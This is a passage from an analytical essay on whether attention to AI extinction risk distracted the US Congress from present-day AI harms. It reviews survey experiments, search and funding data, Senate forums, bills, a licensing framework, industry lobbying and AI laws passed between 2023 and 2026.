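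| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result leaned toward distraction, the −0.42 in the second study. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and deserves more weight. The two studies also differed in method, since participants in the third were all American and rated every statement, while those in the second rated one statement from each category.

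The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or job loss. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This public concern could help keep Congress's attention on present-day harms, since legislators want to be re-elected.

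But a survey respondent can rate both risks nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair can't hold two hearings in one slot. A senator may also hear from a fellow every day for a year, which is far more exposure than the five headlines participants read once. And Politico's story was largely about a handful of offices, so an average over thousands of people is weak evidence of what happened to the three senators closest to Schumer on AI.

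Evidence from news coverage has the same limitation, but it doesn't suggest that extinction risk crowded out other harms either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news from 27 countries and found that existential risk was a small part of the reporting, ranking fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk.

### Searches, followers and grants

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald looked outside experiments for evidence that attention to extinction risk distracts from present-day harms. He worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the existential-risk camp than to the present-day-harms camp.

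He compared Google searches before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations and searches for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, while searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by 0.5. General interest in AI was rising, which could have hidden a distraction effect, so he also estimated a causal model. It assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and present-day harms, and that any other influences on the two are independent of each other.

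In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk changed searches for algorithmic bias by +0.2 (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.39). The effect on searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). For copyright it was −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10). Grunewald treated copyright as the one possible exception to his finding that attention to existential risk did not distract from present-day harms, and noted that the term covers much more than AI. But his estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02), and its interval excludes zero.

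He admitted that the model was inaccurate and the evidence was weak. A single event, such as a televised Senate hearing, could lead people to search for both subjects at once, which would violate the assumption of independence.

His Twitter follower figures support the same conclusion as most of the searches. Several prominent critics of present-day harms, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained followers faster around the time extinction made the news. They were also among the best-known opponents of the extinction narrative, so the dispute over it may have brought them followers.

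Grunewald's figures on philanthropy are more concrete. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That month Ford also gave DAIR, Gebru's research institute, $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation gave the League another $500,000 in 2023, though possibly before the spring. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to work on present-day harms, without saying by when they would give it.

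Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the August figures could partly reflect earlier priorities. Still, the figures make it unlikely that funding for present-day harms disappeared immediately. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, made a narrower complaint, telling Politico that funding for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided". The figures don't refute this, because a grant to a research institute doesn't place anyone in a senator's office.

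### The distraction argument under analysis

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI. The second premise is that these four effects would distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

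They found most of the causal claims unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tech executives have a prominent voice in AI policy, but large companies dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about rogue AI.

The effect on politicians is the most relevant to Congress, but their evidence on it is thin. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Neither man was setting a legislature's agenda. A governor signs or vetoes bills that legislators have already chosen to work on, and crowding out would happen earlier, when legislators make that choice.

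Swoboda and colleagues concluded that fears of distraction "may be overstated", but conceded that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present-day harms might want companies to remove bias from their training data, but doing so might do nothing to reduce existential risk. Much of their evidence came from Grunewald, so their paper adds little independent support for his findings. Co-author Risto Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI development.

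### Evidence about institutions

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a legislature, even in 2025 or 2026. Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the risks of treating AI as human in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They read Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence that attention to extinction risk does not distract individuals from present-day harms, but thought its effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention were still an open question.

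The limited evidence about governments supports the critics more than the surveys do. Grunewald counted four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three on subjects related to existential risk and one on democracy, human rights and fairness. He accepted this as some evidence of crowding out. But the organisers had said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present-day harms, which would make the summit's focus part of a division of labour. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) reported a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers had documented and the mostly hypothetical issues in influential international governance initiatives. The critics would expect such a gap, but it could have other causes.

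One of those causes may be the technology industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Witness seats, like hearing slots, are limited, and the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the industry. Leach examined how they talked about AI and its regulation, but did not measure whether one kind of risk displaced another.

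## What did Congress do about each kind of harm?

If the fellows crowded out present-day harms, we would expect Congress to have advanced measures against catastrophic risk, and to have held fewer hearings and introduced fewer bills on present-day harms than it otherwise would have. We would also expect offices that hosted fellows to have neglected those harms more than similar offices did. Even failed bills on catastrophic risk count as evidence, since they use up staff time.

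The critics were right that the vocabulary changed. In *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), a survey from George Washington University's IDDP, Anna Lenhart wrote that the major shift in recent months was the framing of "near-term risks" and "existential risks". Bills in the previous Congress had mostly dealt with what people now called near-term risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

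Members of Congress kept introducing bills on present-day harms, though. *List of AI bills before Congress* (2024), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, covers major bills over two years and had 41 entries by April 2024. Eleven concerned deepfakes, and eight would have required companies to disclose AI-generated content or training data. Such counts are a weak measure of effort, since a senator can introduce a bill and never work on it again.

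### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Between September and December 2023, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine closed AI Insight Forums for senators. Three of the four hosted Horizon fellows, so a tilt toward extinction risk would be most likely to show up in these forums.

Judging by the topics listed in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap*, one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios and five were mainly about present-day matters: work, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, and "high impact uses". The senators later discussed civil rights under that last heading. The other three forums were the opening session, one on innovation and one on national security.

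Even the doomsday forum had a mixed guest list. According to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), the guests included the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction. They also included a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the director of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

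The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. Its most concrete goal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. On most other subjects, they encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore" something. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and to estimate how likely and dangerous it was. They also wanted committees to consider expert advice on AI-enhanced bioweapons and to work out when a model should need testing before release.

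The senators were at least as specific about several present-day harms. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and suggested that committees consider banning AI for social scoring. They were vaguer about bias, acknowledging only that "some have concerns" about it and encouraging committees to explore how AI affects different groups.

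Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups and had attended the first forum, called the roadmap "scant on details, especially the guardrails" in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Schumer thought it was "balanced" between innovation and risk. On 20 May, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" in response.

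The shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), lists eleven areas where its contributors wanted laws, including racial justice, immigration, labour and climate change. They complained that the roadmap covered only a few of them, and that the forum on high-impact uses had included no critics of police technology. They also quoted the law professor Spencer Overton, who counted 28 uses of "innovation" in the roadmap and three of "bias", two of them in the appendix.

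These groups agreed with the fellows' critics that Congress was neglecting present-day harms, but they blamed the tech industry. They wrote that 41 percent of forum participants were affiliated with the industry and that the process had served corporate interests. Their executive summary doesn't mention extinction risk. Tact is unlikely to be the reason, since the signatories included Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, two of the best-known opponents of the extinction narrative. The omission is fairly good evidence that people who followed the forums closely saw industry as the main obstacle.

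### Bills from the offices that hosted fellows

The table shows the main AI bills that the four senators led or co-led in 2023 and 2024. It draws on *AI Legislation*, a tracker from the law firm Mintz, and on announcements and news reports. It probably misses some bills, particularly ones on which the senators were minor cosponsors.

| Senator | Bill | Purpose | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | CREATE AI Act (2023) | Give researchers computing power and data | Neither |
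| Rounds | AI Bug Bounty Act (2023) | Find flaws in the Defense Department's AI | Neither |
| Rounds | AI Advancement Act (2023) | Study weaknesses in military AI and the regulation of AI in finance | Mostly neither |
| Rounds | Package of five bills (2024) | Biomedical data, AI tests by financial firms, a report on financial regulation, consumer education, military shipyards | Mostly neither |
| Rounds and Heinrich | MedShield Act (2024) | Use AI to prepare for pandemics | Catastrophic, but not caused by AI |
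| Young, with Maria Cantwell | Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Promote AI innovation and safety standards | Potentially both |
| Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Let people sue over harmful AI-generated content | Present-day |

None of these bills is mainly about extinction, and only Blumenthal's is mainly about present-day harms. Rounds said his 2024 package would help the country toward "unleashing AI innovation" (Office of Senator Rounds, *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*). The bills from Heinrich and Rounds therefore support half of the critics' complaint. The two senators did little about bias, but they worked mostly on research, defence and finance rather than extinction.

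Other senators wrote the bias bills. Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies assess the effects of algorithms that decide access to essential services. Edward Markey's Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act would have given federal agencies that use or oversee algorithms a civil rights office to look for discrimination. Neither senator is known to have had a Horizon fellow at the time, as the critics would expect. But both are liberal Democrats, while Rounds is a conservative Republican with a strong interest in defence, so their offices would probably have differed even without fellows. Too few offices hosted fellows for a properly matched comparison.

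Markey also shows that a senator can work on both kinds of harm. Five months before his bias bill, he and the Republican Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. Budd's office described their target as "potential catastrophic threats" in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*. One of the bills went to a Senate committee on 19 July 2023 and had not advanced by the following May, according to ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

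Young's bill fits the charge better than any other in the table. It would have permanently established in law the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Cantwell, the lead sponsor, chaired the Commerce Committee, which had hired its former Horizon fellow. People worried about catastrophic risk wanted such an institute, but so did others. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) lists the bill among several with broad bipartisan and industry support.

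Ted Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans kept the AI Safety Institute bill and several other AI bills out of must-pass legislation, because Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. After the November 2024 elections, Senate Republicans withdrew from the wider negotiations. The DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate but not the House. Neither bill became law that session, so Congress didn't choose the AI Safety Institute over deepfake victims.

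### The licensing framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law. It would have required companies to get a licence to develop general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get one, a company would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, according to the outline from Blumenthal's office.

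Licensing is the policy on which Open Philanthropy's network was most likely to have steered Congress, if it did so at all, because much of the network supported it. As Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. The director of Georgetown's CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, told the same committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

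Raji objected that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

Who is right depends on where the threshold lies. Levine's reply holds if only models that the richest companies can afford to train need a licence. But the senators used GPT-4 as their example, and the cost of training a model that good has fallen quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon have covered smaller companies. A start-up selling facial recognition would have needed a licence from the beginning. Within the industry, Microsoft's president praised the framework, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, while Anthropic's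 co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that licensing "looks like picking winners".

This dispute was about competition, so it doesn't show whether present-day harms lost attention. The rest of the framework is better evidence. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for violating civil rights and privacy. They also wanted a ban on explicit deepfakes of real people and a right to human review when AI makes a decision against someone. The licensing body would have monitored AI's effects on employment. The proposal most attractive to people worried about extinction was also one of the broadest on present-day harms.

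Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley never introduced a licensing bill in that Congress. They did try to pass their bill on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, but Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

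The pair returned to advanced AI in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would keep an advanced model off the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This is close to a licensing requirement. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* explains that the tests would cover weaponization and loss of control. The bill therefore focuses more on existential risk than the 2023 framework did.

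Hawley and Blumenthal continued to address present-day harms. They had introduced a bill on personal data in July, and *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) presents the testing programme as a way to track risks to civil liberties and labour protections as well as national security. The Senate sent the testing bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired.

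### The industry's influence

Leach's study of six Senate hearings on AI oversight offers another explanation for the neglect of present-day harms. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that held them. Two of the six were about present-day problems, one on AI's effect on journalism and the other on election deepfakes.

Leach found that industry witnesses repeated three ideas that senators then adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must stay ahead of China. Witnesses tended to describe the benefits as future possibilities, but some senators dropped the qualifications. Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that such promises made current harms, including scams against older people, seem acceptable in exchange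 for the benefits.

On this account, Congress set aside present-day harms because of optimism about AI, and fear of extinction had little to do with it. The belief that AI was inevitable also hindered people worried about extinction. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

Industry dominated the witness list less than Leach suggests. She writes in one place that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but elsewhere she gives the total as 21, which matches her appendix. The appendix classifies eight participants purely as tech industry and lists another five with a mixed or former connection to the industry. She also chose passages to illustrate themes, so her study makes the industry explanation plausible but can't show how much of the neglect it accounts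 for.

The industry also lobbied directly against rules on advanced AI. In 2024, Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its backers argued that AI was a crucial business opportunity and that strict safety rules would give China the advantage. A year earlier, Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, but by then he was unconvinced that Congress had to act. Young told Politico that the more people learned about some models, "the more comfortable they are" with the steps the government had already taken. Hosting a Horizon fellow had evidently not made him an advocate of strict rules, although that fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

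### The executive order

People worried about catastrophic risk had more success with the White House. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which RAND helped draft, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to address discrimination in areas such as housing and criminal justice, and told the Labor Department to develop principles for protecting workers from AI's harms. Biden could easily include both kinds of risk because an executive order doesn't have to compete for hearing time or win votes in Congress. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

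### What became law

Congress's defence act for 2024, which became law in December 2023, contained several AI provisions. Three of them were also in Rounds's AI Advancement Act: a reward programme for finding flaws in military AI, a study of its weaknesses and a report on AI regulation in finance. These three provisions were the clearest legislative success for any of the four senators, and they had little to do with extinction or bias.

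The most important federal law on a harm from AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request from the victim. It addresses a present-day harm, and Congress has passed no comparable law on existential risk. But hardly anyone in either party defends this harm, so the act's passage is weak evidence of whether Congress would pass a law on biased hiring or surveillance.

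Three days after Trump signed the act, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The ban's opponents included the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, the Democratic senators Cantwell and Markey, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Groups worried about catastrophic risk campaigned against the ban alongside unions and child-safety advocates, because it threatened state laws on both kinds of harm.

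The proposal returned in December 2025, when Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws and called for a single national framework. In 2026, Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages that would override state laws while protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", according to MeriTalk. The White House's own framework would let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children but not regulate AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That division would be worse for state laws on catastrophic risk than for those on present-day harms, because catastrophic-risk laws usually regulate the companies that develop the models.

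Many of the newer bills in Congress are about jobs, children or copyright. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* includes a bill from Cruz on parental controls for chatbots, one from Hawley that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI, and one from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on copyrighted training data. It also includes Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would fund forecasts of AI's effects on employment and require employers to disclose when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Banks's office has hosted a Horizon fellow, but it is not publicly known whether the fellow worked on the bill.

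Few of these bills have got far. The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether AI companies had used their work. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 16 June.
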